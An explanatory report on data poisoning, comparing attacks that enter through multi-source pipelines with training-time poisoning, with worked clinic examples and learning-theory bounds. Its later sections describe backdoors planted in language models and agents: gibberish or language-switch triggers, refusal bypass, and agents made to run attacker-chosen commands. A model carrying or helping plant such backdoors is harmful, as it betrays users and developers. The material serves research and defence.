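# Data poisoning through multi-source data pipelines compared with training-time poisoning

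## What is data poisoning, and what changes when data come from many sources?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing records in a dataset to change what somebody later computes from it. A record is one row of a table, one document or one labelled example. Researchers first found such attacks in computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest cases to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and 2008, when the target was spam filters.

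Most later work concerns machine learning, so the usual definitions are narrow. NIST describes an adversary who controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as injecting crafted samples into a model's training set to manipulate the model's behaviour. The EU's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also ties the term to attempts to manipulate "the training data set". These definitions leave out many cases. A group of hospitals that averages patient outcomes is not training a model in the everyday sense, yet someone who sends it false patient records can change the result. Some statisticians now call that poisoning too, and the wider sense is more useful for pooled data. "Training-time poisoning" can then mean data poisoning that targets the behaviour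 of a trained machine-learning model.

Records normally pass through a data pipeline, which collects, filters, merges and sometimes weights them before they are used in an analysis or a training run. A source is any party or channel that supplies records and that the analyst can tell apart from the rest, such as a hospital site, a vendor, a contributor account or a web domain. Pooled data are records from several sources merged into one dataset. According to Zhao and colleagues, attackers find their opening at the collection stage, where developers rely on open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) raises the same concern about studies of drug safety and public policy, which draw on hospitals, registries, contractors and data brokers with uneven quality controls.

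Three settings cover most cases. In the first, several hospitals pool patient records to estimate a drug's effect. Each record holds a patient's characteristics, whether the patient took the drug and what happened afterwards. Each hospital is a source, and the output is a single number with a margin of error. In the second, a company trains an image classifier on labelled photographs from several contributors. Each contributor account is a source, and the output is a model that will classify new photographs. In the third, a developer trains a language model on text from many websites. Each document is a record, each web domain is a source, and there is too much text for anyone to read it all.

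### Route and target

"Multi-source" describes how bad records enter the data, while "training-time" describes what they damage. An attack can be either or both.

An intruder could poison a laboratory's classifier, trained on a single archive of labelled scans, by changing some of the labels and leaving the scans alone. Zhao and colleagues call this a label modification attack. Language models are also trained, but on data from many sources, and an attacker could run some of the websites that the developer scrapes.

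*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes an attack on a statistical estimate made from a single source. The target is a Bayesian analyst, who combines prior beliefs with a dataset to reach a probability distribution over some unknown quantity. The attacker intercepts the dataset and can only delete or duplicate records. Each record gets a whole-number weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 3 keeps three copies. There is a limit on the total number of deletions and extra copies, and another on the number of copies of any single record. Within those limits, the attacker looks for weights that push a chosen summary of the distribution, such as the average value of one regression coefficient, towards a chosen figure. In the paper's experiments, deleting a handful of observations could flip the analyst's decision.

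Kim studies an append-only attack on a statistical estimate computed from many data sources. The attacker can add records but cannot change or delete existing ones. The attacker chooses the new records from a catalogue of plausible patients, all of whom would pass the usual checks, to raise or lower the reported effect of a treatment.

These cases can overlap. Kim's estimator contains fitted models that predict who receives the treatment and what outcome to expect. If the analyst refits these models after new records arrive, an added record changes the estimate both directly and through the models, so an attack on the estimate is partly an attack on trained models.

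The line between one source and many is also unclear, because it depends on whether the analyst has kept a record of where the data came from. Ten hospitals' records in a file without a site column are, for most purposes, one source. Opinion polls have the same ambiguity. The political scientist Sean Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 synthetic respondents could have changed which candidate led in polls from the final week before the 2024 US election, according to Campaigns and Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*. A pollster who sees only "the panel" has one source in such a poll, while one who can tell respondent accounts apart has hundreds.

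### Ten clinics

In a made-up example, ten clinics prescribe a blood-pressure drug and report how far each patient's blood pressure fell. The number of sources is N = 10, and each supplies r = 100 records, so the reference dataset, meaning the records before any attack, has n = 1,000 records. The average fall is 8 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). The pipeline rejects any value above 40 mmHg as implausible.

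One clinic is corrupt. Write k for the number of sources under the attacker's control and α = k/N for the corrupted-source fraction, here 0.1. The corrupt clinic adds q invented patients, each with a fall of 40. It can add at most b of them, the append budget. Each invented patient stands 32 above the reference average, so the new average is (1,000 × 8 + 40q)/(1,000 + q). Subtract the old average of 8 and what remains is the movement, the change in the direction the attacker wants:

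movement = 32q / (1,000 + q)

Kim derives a general formula that sums how far each new record's score lies from the reference estimate, in the attacker's direction, and divides the total by n + q. The treatment-effect estimate is also an average of one score per record, so the formula applies to it too, provided nobody refits the models inside it.

| Invented patients (q) | Movement (mmHg) | Reported average (mmHg) |
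|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 8.63 |
| 67 | 2.01 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 2.91 | 10.91 |
| 1,000 | 16.00 | 24.00 |
| 10,000 | 29.09 | 37.09 |

With no limit on its records, the corrupt clinic can move the average almost to 40 despite the nine honest clinics. The source capacity, c, is the largest number of attacker-chosen records that can enter through a given source or group of sources. If the pipeline accepts at most 20 extra records from any clinic, c is 20 for each clinic. The corrupt clinic can then add only the smaller of its budget, b, and c, so it can move the average by at most 0.63, however large b is.

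Suppose also that a committee will recommend the drug if the average fall reaches 10. Without the cap, one clinic can achieve this by inventing 67 patients. With the cap, four clinics must collude, because three at their caps move the average by 1.81, which is not enough, and four move it by 2.37, which is.

The damage depends on more than the fraction α. Suppose the corrupt clinic adds no patients but falsifies the records of its own 100, whose true average fall was also 8, so that each shows a fall of 40. The dataset stays at 1,000 records and the average moves by 3.2, which is α times 32. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, consider this type of attacker, who may rewrite everything in the corrupted sources while each source keeps the same number of records. One corrupt clinic in ten can therefore move the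 average by 0.63, 3.2 or 29, depending on what the pipeline lets it do. On the web, where one domain may hold a few pages and another a few million, a count of corrupt sources is even less informative without their sizes.

### What several sources change

When data come from many sources, an attacker may control only some of them, and the records from the others arrive intact. Konstantinov and colleagues show that this restriction is not enough to protect a learner that merges all the data and then applies a method designed for a single dataset. An attacker confined to a fixed set of sources can still keep such a learner from approaching the best achievable error, however many records each source sends. In their analysis, robust learning is possible because the learner can use information about which records came from the same source.

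In the clinic example, an analyst who still has the site column can compute ten clinic averages and report their median. Even if the corrupt clinic then sends ten thousand patients with a fall of 40, the median will stay within the range of the nine honest averages. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) calls keeping each source's data in a separate sandbox in this way "source-based learning". A small set of trusted records can help further. With such a set, the method in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) could learn successfully even when more than half of the available data were corrupted or uninformative.

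Using source labels to take the median of clinic averages, however, gives a clinic with 20 patients the same weight as one with 2,000, so the result estimates something different from the average over patients. Whether that matters depends on how much the clinics differ.

Honest sources also differ. A rural clinic with older patients might report an average fall of 14 where the others report 8. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all the original data come from the same distribution, and they say the problem becomes much harder without that assumption. They cite a 2018 result by Qiao for sources whose inputs differ but whose correct labels follow one common rule. In that setting, a learner can still robustly find a good classifier for each source, but not one classifier for all of them. *The poison of dimensionality* treats differences between sources as normal in most applications, especially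 language models and recommendation systems. These differences make it hard to filter outliers, because a clinic that stands out may be corrupt or may be the only one that treats a particular group of patients.

Having several sources also changes how contributions can be limited. Even in a single dataset, Naveiro and colleagues cap the number of copies of any one record. With several sources, a limit can also apply to whoever sent the record, and limits can be nested. A small example in Kim allows one record per patient profile, two per contributor, three per site and five overall. Kim calls such limits nested capacities, meaning that any two of the groups they apply to either don't overlap or one contains the other.

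### Errors, differences and attacks on finished models

A faulty blood-pressure cuff can shift an average as much as fraud can, but nobody chooses the size or direction of the cuff's error, whereas an attacker looks for the records that do the most damage. In Kim's simulations, with a true effect of 0.5 and added records equal to 1% of the dataset, plausible records chosen at random left the median estimate within 0.001 of its original value. Strategically chosen records moved it by 0.113 to 1.761, depending on how much the treated and untreated patients had in common.

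Some cases fall between deliberate poisoning and accidental error. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran one survey on seven platforms and flagged responses that looked like the work of AI agents. The flagged share ranged from 6% to 41%, against 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. One question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. On the platform with the most flagged responses, the average rating was 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person, and it dropped to 1.22 once the researchers removed the flagged responses. The bad records therefore did distort an estimate. But people who let an AI agent fill in a survey probably want the participation fee and don't care about the average, and some of the flagged responses may have come from humans who pasted in text. Without an intention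 to change the result, this is contamination rather than poisoning. Worst-case mathematics still applies, because a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change an output by more than a stated amount, also covers an accident that stays within the same limits.

Natural differences between sites can also move the pooled average. If a clinic begins to treat older patients and sends their records, the average may change because the population has changed. Kim calls this estimand drift, the estimand being the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The new average may be correct for the new population. Checking whether each record is true cannot separate drift from poisoning, because a clinic can poison the data with true records by submitting only those of the patients who responded best in order to raise the average.

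Attacks on a model already in use are easier to distinguish from data poisoning because they don't change the training data. In what NIST calls an evasion attack, an attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it makes a mistake. Model poisoning, another NIST category, means tampering with the model's parameters. It is most common in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send updates to a shared model instead of the data itself.

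An attacker can use the same web page for two different attacks on a language model. The attack is data poisoning if a developer scrapes the attacker's text into a training set. NIST separately lists indirect prompt injection, in which a trained model reads the page during a task and follows an instruction hidden there.

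## How does poisoning of a trained model work?

An attacker can poison a model without access to it, by altering its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model makes few errors on the training records. If the attacker has made some of those records misleading, the developer's own training run produces bad behaviour in the model.

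### What attackers want and how they go about it

Suppose one of the contributors who supply photographs to train the company's image classifier works for a rival. This contributor might want the classifier to make more mistakes of every kind, but that is hard to hide because the company will test the classifier on photographs it trusts and see a poor score. A less noticeable goal is to change the output on only a few chosen inputs, for instance so that the classifier accepts one counterfeit handbag as genuine.

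A backdoor is even harder to notice. The classifier works normally unless a photograph contains a trigger, such as a small sticker of a certain shape, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors as dormant during normal testing. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it by chance. The report also calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repair can weaken a backdoor but the defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

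The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, for example. This takes no skill, and a reviewer can catch it by looking at the photograph. To create a backdoor, the attacker usually inserts a trigger into some training records and pairs it with the desired output, so the model learns the trigger as a shortcut. Models also learn shortcuts without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses natural trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

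An attacker can also keep the labels correct, or at least correct-looking, and alter the photographs too slightly for a reviewer to notice. A dog still looks like a dog and is still labelled "dog", but training on the photograph makes the model more likely to misclassify some other image. Such records are difficult to produce because the attacker has to predict how they will affect a model that doesn't exist yet.

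### One optimisation inside another

Write D for the honest records, P for the attacker's records and θ for the model's parameters. The learner picks the parameters that minimise its loss L, a measure of error on the training records. The attacker picks records, up to the budget b, to maximise a different score, A. That score might be the finished model's error rate, or how often the model gives the chosen output after the trigger. Together they form a two-level problem:

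maximise A(θ̂) over all P with at most b records,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

Every candidate P has its own θ̂, so the attacker has to train a model from beginning to end to score a single candidate exactly. A gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, would narrow the search. But to compute it, the attacker must work out how each pixel of each poisoned photograph affects the final parameters through thousands of training steps. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2017), this complexity had confined earlier attacks to a limited class of two-category learners. Muñoz-González and Lupu computed the gradient while running the learning procedure in reverse, which reduced the computation enough to make attacks on neural networks feasible.

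Influence functions avoid the retraining altogether. They start from a model already trained on honest data, with parameters θ₀, and estimate how far the parameters would move if new records made up a small fraction ε of the data. For a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give the shift, to a first approximation, as

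θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on the new records minus the average gradient on the old ones, so it measures how strongly the new records push the parameters and in which direction. H is the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the honest data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. An attacker can estimate H once and then compare thousands of candidate records by their g, without training another model.

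For the ten-clinic average, this approximation is close when there are few invented patients but not when there are many. Like a trained model, the average minimises a loss, in this case the sum of squared distances to the records. One invented patient with a fall of 40 mmHg has an influence of (40 − 8)/1,000, or 0.032 mmHg. For twenty such patients, the influences add up to 0.64, and the average actually moves by 0.63. For a thousand, they add up to 32, but the average moves by only 16 because the invented patients now make up half the data. The approximation is rougher in a large neural network, since H is far too big to compute in full and the loss may have many minima.

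In gradient matching, the attacker considers a single training step instead of the end of training. The attacker computes the gradient that would push the model towards the desired mistake, then alters the poisoned records until they produce a gradient in roughly the same direction. *Witches' Brew* (2020) applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with a budget of 1% of the training data. It was faster and more effective than MetaPoison, an earlier attack on the two-level problem. The match is usually imperfect. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) notes that a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. There may therefore be no photograph that produces exactly the desired gradient, although the paper's poisoned records still had a significant effect on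 training.

More recently, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed the gradient through an entire training run on CIFAR-10 and used it to choose 1,000 of the 40,000 training records, or 2.5%. Accuracy on the test photographs fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The strongest earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers had altered the training procedure to make such gradients usable, and an outside contributor might not know the procedure at all.

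### Errors that no learner can avoid

A different training procedure might have resisted that attack. Learning theorists have asked how much damage even the best possible learner cannot avoid. Their answers depend on the fraction of bad records, η, which differs from the fraction of corrupted sources, α, whenever sources vary in size.

The classical result is from Kearns and Li (1988). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof of it. In Kearns and Li's model of malicious noise, the attacker gets the chance to replace each record independently with probability η, and may submit anything in its place, with any label. They showed that a learner that must achieve an error below ε on every possible distribution of data cannot tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. Equivalently, at a rate of η, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η).

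The proof constructs a case in which the learner cannot tell which of two rules is true. Suppose two rules for classifying animal photographs differ only on one unusual animal, which is a dog under one rule and a fox under the other. The animal appears in one-ninth of genuine photographs. The attacker supplies 100 of the 1,000 training photographs, so η is 0.1. The 900 genuine photographs include about 100 of the unusual animal with its true label, and the attacker's 100 all show the same animal with the other label. The learner therefore receives about 100 photographs of the animal labelled "dog" and 100 labelled "fox", and it would receive the same mix if the other rule were true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means misclassifying one-ninth of genuine photographs, or 11.1%, which is 0.1/0.9.

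With a million photographs, the tally becomes 100,000 against 100,000. The learner estimates the mixture more precisely, but the mixture is the same under both rules, so this doesn't help. Only a different kind of information can help, such as which records came from the same source.

For an append-only attack, η is q/(n + q), so the floor η/(1 − η) simplifies to q/n, the number of bad records per honest record.

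*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which halves the minimum error. The difference is probably that this limit allows learners to toss a coin for each photograph of the unusual animal, so they would get only half of those photographs wrong.

Other attackers can choose which records to corrupt. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) defines nasty noise as a model in which the attacker inspects all the clean records before deciding which to replace. Bshouty and colleagues, who introduced this model in 2002, put the floor on error at 2η. In the example, suppose the unusual animal appears in a fifth of genuine photographs, or about 200 of 1,000. The attacker finds them and flips the labels of 100. The votes are again equal, but a wrong guess now gives an error of 20% for the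 same η of 0.1. Malicious noise removes honest records at random, whereas this attacker removes honest records of the unusual animal. An intruder who can edit a finished dataset can choose records this way, unlike a contributor who can only send new ones.

Random mistakes have a different effect. If a careless annotator flips each label with probability η, Diochnos shows that a rule with a true error of R will disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With η at 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, and more data make the gap easier to detect. Under Diochnos's formula for a sufficient sample size, 20% noise multiplies the number of records by about 2.8. He also shows that the problem is statistically no harder when records are selected at random and an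 adversary decides whether to flip each selected label. The floors therefore come from the attacker's freedom to concentrate wrong labels on one part of the data, rather than from wrong labels as such.

These floors apply to the worst arrangement of data, and the best possible learner might reach them. Ordinary training can do much worse. In the metagradient experiment, the attacker could choose what to corrupt, so corrupting 2.5% of the data corresponds to an error floor of 5%, but the actual error rose from 7.6% to 22%.

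### From fractions to counts

If damage depends on the fraction of bad records, a very large dataset should be hard to poison. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that if far fewer than 1 in m records are bad, a sample of m records probably contains none. Larger language models therefore seemed harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, often assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that is 260 million poisoned tokens.

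In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained three models for each combination. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

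A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by at least 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 for every model size, while 100 weren't enough to create a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

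A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, except that the attack needed more of them when they were concentrated in the same training batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, which would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

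The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the language switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. However, with 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of 16.

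It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch in Pythia, and a round of fine-tuning meant to imitate safety training nearly eliminated it. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic safety training. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was much smaller than frontier models. The experiments are strong evidence that clean data alone does not dilute a simple backdoor in models up to that size, but they do not show what happens with harder behaviour or after a full training pipeline.

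### Why a tiny fraction can be enough

The backdoor worked with only 0.00016% of the data poisoned, even though the error floor at that fraction would be around two in a million. The floors apply to error averaged over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger phrase. A model can therefore produce gibberish after every trigger and still have an average error close to zero.

The dog-and-fox example also suggests why extra clean text didn't help. The attacker in that example needed one wrong label for every right one, because correctly labeled photographs of the same animal would otherwise have outweighed the mislabeled ones. If no clean document contains the trigger, nothing in the clean text contradicts the poisoned documents, however much of it the developer adds. An attacker who wants to change the model's answer to a common question doesn't have this advantage, because the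 clean text contains many competing answers.

General loss of quality does depend on the poisoned share of the data. Halder and colleagues pretrained language models with various shares of random poison and compared each, on clean text, with a matching model trained without poison. The relative increase in perplexity was close to Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Their theory predicts an exponent a of 2 if everything is smooth and training has reached its optimum, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponent they measured was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They hypothesize that in real language models this results from rare but important examples in the data and from training that stops before it has fully converged. With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned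 documents does less general damage as the corpus grows.

### Harder targets

A more demanding backdoor may need far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer through its command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text and tested the agents after three further stages of clean training.

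With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed in every case tested, at all three model sizes. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The attacker has to place the trigger where the agent will read it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
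| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not reported | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not reported | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and neither the count nor the share of poisoned documents explains the pattern well. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Their main experiments, with three runs each, poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents. The largest model in these experiments produced the command on 10.5% of prompts with the same kind of trigger. With a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request, it did so on 92.7% of prompts and in about half of all single attempts.

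This doesn't overturn the result for gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested their main backdoor during pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured success after later training stages. A score of zero at that point could mean that 250 documents never taught the behaviour, or that clean training removed it. Either way, the 250-document figure doesn't apply to every backdoor in every model.

Even the number of poisoned examples may be too coarse a measure to predict whether an attack succeeds. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for targeted poisoning of instruction-following models, repeated its attacks with different random selections of poisoned examples. Most results were fairly stable, but in a few settings the success rate had a standard deviation of more than 10 percentage points. In those settings, the wording of the few selected examples seemed to matter more than the overall design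 of the attack.

Larger models may also be more vulnerable to some attacks and less to others. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, with the naturally occurring trigger and the same 100 billion tokens for every model, the success rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% for larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder attack that shifts a model's preference between two named entities. At the same poisoned share, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% without poison. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The two experiments used different models and different later training, so the type of attack may not be the only reason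 their results differ.

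## What can an attacker control in a pipeline with many sources?

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in their language models' training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get records in through some part of the pipeline, and that part determines whether the attacker can add, change or delete records and how much of the other data the attacker can see.

### Five positions

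| Position | Add records? | Change or delete records? | Knowledge of the data and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest site or contributor | Yes | Only its own | Its own records, often the study plan |
| Compromised vendor or broker | Yes | Anything it passes on | Its own deliveries and those of its suppliers |
| Outsider using an open channel | Yes | Only their own posts | Whatever is public |
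| One person behind many accounts | Yes, through each account | Only those accounts' records | Whatever is public |
| Someone who controls the merging step | Yes | Any record from any source | All the data, often the analysis too |

A hospital in a joint study writes its own records, so it can invent patients, change outcomes or leave people out. It usually can't see the other hospitals' records, but it may have the study plan and published figures for similar patients. These can be enough to work out which false records would affect the results most.

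A vendor's ability to alter data depends on its job. A firm that only labels photographs can change the labels but not the photographs. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) models an attacker of this kind, who knows the whole training set and can change the labels of any chosen fraction of it below one half. The attacker can also train a model on the clean data to find the labels most worth changing. A data broker, however, can alter everything it passes on, including records it bought from honest suppliers.

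*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) considers pipelines that scrape social media or collect data from crowd workers. An outsider can contribute data but normally can't change anyone else's records, and moderation and per-user limits make it hard to supply a large share of the data. But an outsider may know more about the rest of the data than a hospital does, because anyone can read the public pages that a developer will scrape.

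A limit on each user fails if one person opens many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The attacker has to create the accounts, maintain them and keep moderators from noticing. On an open channel, false accounts also increase the number of sources. If 900 honest people contribute, 100 false accounts make up a tenth of all sources, and 900 make up half. The usual formal models assume a fixed list of N sources, so they don't describe an attacker who can keep adding to it.

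Someone who controls the merging step can change any record and rewrite the site column, for instance by filing invented patients under the names of honest hospitals. Comparing sources doesn't help against this attacker, who decides what each source appears to have sent. The analyst would instead need an independent copy of each delivery. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure from their study and assume a trusted training environment.

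### What it is worth to see the other data

An attacker who never submits a false record can still benefit from seeing the honest ones. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), the attacker inspects all the honest records and then adds other correctly labeled records. These may repeat existing records or come from parts of the input space where honest data never appear. The learner receives all the records shuffled together. According to *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026), the difficulty comes entirely from the attacker's inspection of the honest records. If the attacker must choose the additions without seeing those records, a learner can still reduce its error at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as it could from the honest records alone.

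*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) reports a similar divide for attackers who can replace up to a fraction p of the records, again using only correct labels. Whether learning remains possible depends on whether the attacker chooses which records to replace before or after seeing them.

Suppose the unusual animal that is either a dog or a fox appears in 5% of the photographs, and the attacker may replace 10% of all the photographs. An attacker who looks first can replace every photograph of the animal with a correctly labelled photograph of something else, leaving the learner no data on which it is. An attacker who chooses blindly will miss about nine in ten of the animal's photographs.

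The same paper studies an even more limited attacker, who can only keep each record or replace it with another draw from the same honest distribution. A hospital that quietly drops a patient with disappointing results and enrols the next one acts much like this attacker.

### Attackers who hold whole sources

Theorists usually assume the attacker knows more than most real attackers do, because a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every source's data and knows both the underlying distribution and the learning method. Their two types of attacker differ in how they come to control their sources.

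Let S₁ to S_N be the honest datasets, with r records each, and let T₁ to T_N be the datasets that reach the learner.

- **Fixed-set attacker:** a set C of k sources is settled before anyone sees the data. For every source i outside C, Tᵢ = Sᵢ. For every source inside C, Tᵢ can be any r records the attacker likes.
- **Flexible-set attacker:** the rules are the same, except that the attacker inspects S₁ to S_N first and then chooses which k sources make up C.

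Konstantinov and colleagues use k for the number of intact sources and m for the records in each. This report uses k for the number of corrupted sources and r for the records per source, so the corrupted-source fraction α is k/N in both definitions.

The fixed-set model fits hackers who have already broken into some hospitals in a group, while the flexible-set model fits someone who can look at everybody's data before deciding whom to hack or bribe. Being able to choose is an advantage even before the attacker fabricates any data. Suppose ten hospitals each send 1,000 records about a drug with a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. There are ten cases in all, and by chance three of them are at one hospital. A flexible-set attacker with k = 1 picks that hospital and replaces its records with unremarkable ones, which reduces the count from ten to seven. A fixed-set attacker who does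 the same at the hospital it already controls removes one case on average.

Both definitions fix the number of records per source, so they don't cover a clinic that adds ten thousand invented patients to its usual hundred.

### Attackers who hold part of a source

A hospital may be only partly corrupt. One dishonest clerk might enter a tenth of its records, while honest colleagues enter the rest. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) defines a (k, p)-attacker, which covers this case. The paper uses m for the number of parties, which is N here.

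The attacker picks k of the N sources at the start. The sources then send records one at a time, each normally drawn from that source's own honest distribution. When a corrupted source is due to send a record, the attacker may draw it from a different distribution whose total variation distance from the honest one is at most p. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. The attacker can do nothing at p = 0 and can send anything at p = 1. The dishonest clerk corresponds to k = 1 and p = 0.1, if patients reach the clerks at random.

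The clerk can choose a record based on everything sent so far, but not on honest records still to come. The limit p applies to each record separately. With 1,000 records and p = 0.1, the clerk can expect to tamper with about 100, so the hospital's dataset as a whole may look quite different from an honest one.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a result about any fixed procedure that turns the records into a model. Take some bad outcome, for example that the finished model misdiagnoses a particular patient, and let μ be its probability without an attack. Then there is a (k, p)-attack that raises the probability to at least

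μ^(1 − pk/N)

minus an error that the attacker can make as small as desired with more computation. For small pk/N, the increase is roughly μ ln(1/μ) × pk/N, so for a given μ it is of order p·k/N. For ten sources, the formula gives:

| Corrupted sources (k) | p | pk/N | If μ is 1% | If μ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.05% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6% | 23.5% |
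| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 44.7% |

The attack amplifies an existing weakness. If the bad outcome could never happen with honest data, its probability μ is zero and stays zero. If it happens once in a million times, full control of one source in ten raises that to about four in a million, which may still be too rare to matter. Mahloujifar and colleagues make this point to explain why their theorem doesn't contradict proofs that robust learning is possible. Similarly, the attack can raise the model's average error by an amount proportional to pk/N and to the variance of the error across honest training runs, so the increase is zero if every honest run gives the same error.

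These figures are also minimums, because the attack has to work against every learning procedure, including those with defences. An attacker can do far better against a weak procedure. For example, one clinic that controls all its own records can move a plain pooled average every time.

### How the attack chooses its records

The attack uses rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates at random and throwing away those that fail a test. When the attacker controls the next record, it proceeds as follows:

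1. Draw a candidate record from the source's honest distribution.
2. Simulate the records that all the sources will send afterwards, and run the learning procedure on the result.
3. If the bad outcome occurs, submit the candidate. If not, discard it and start again.

Every record the attacker submits is one that the honest source could have produced, with a correct label.

In a small example, ten clinics each send one vote on a drug, and each honest vote is a "yes" with probability 1/2. The bad outcome is that all ten vote "yes", so μ is 1/1,024. An attacker who controls one clinic draws a vote and simulates the others. A "no" can never lead to the bad outcome, so the attacker always ends up sending a "yes". This doubles the probability of the bad outcome to 1/512, which is the most that any attacker with one clinic could achieve here. The formula gives the same number, since 1/1,024 raised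 to the power 0.9 is 1/512.

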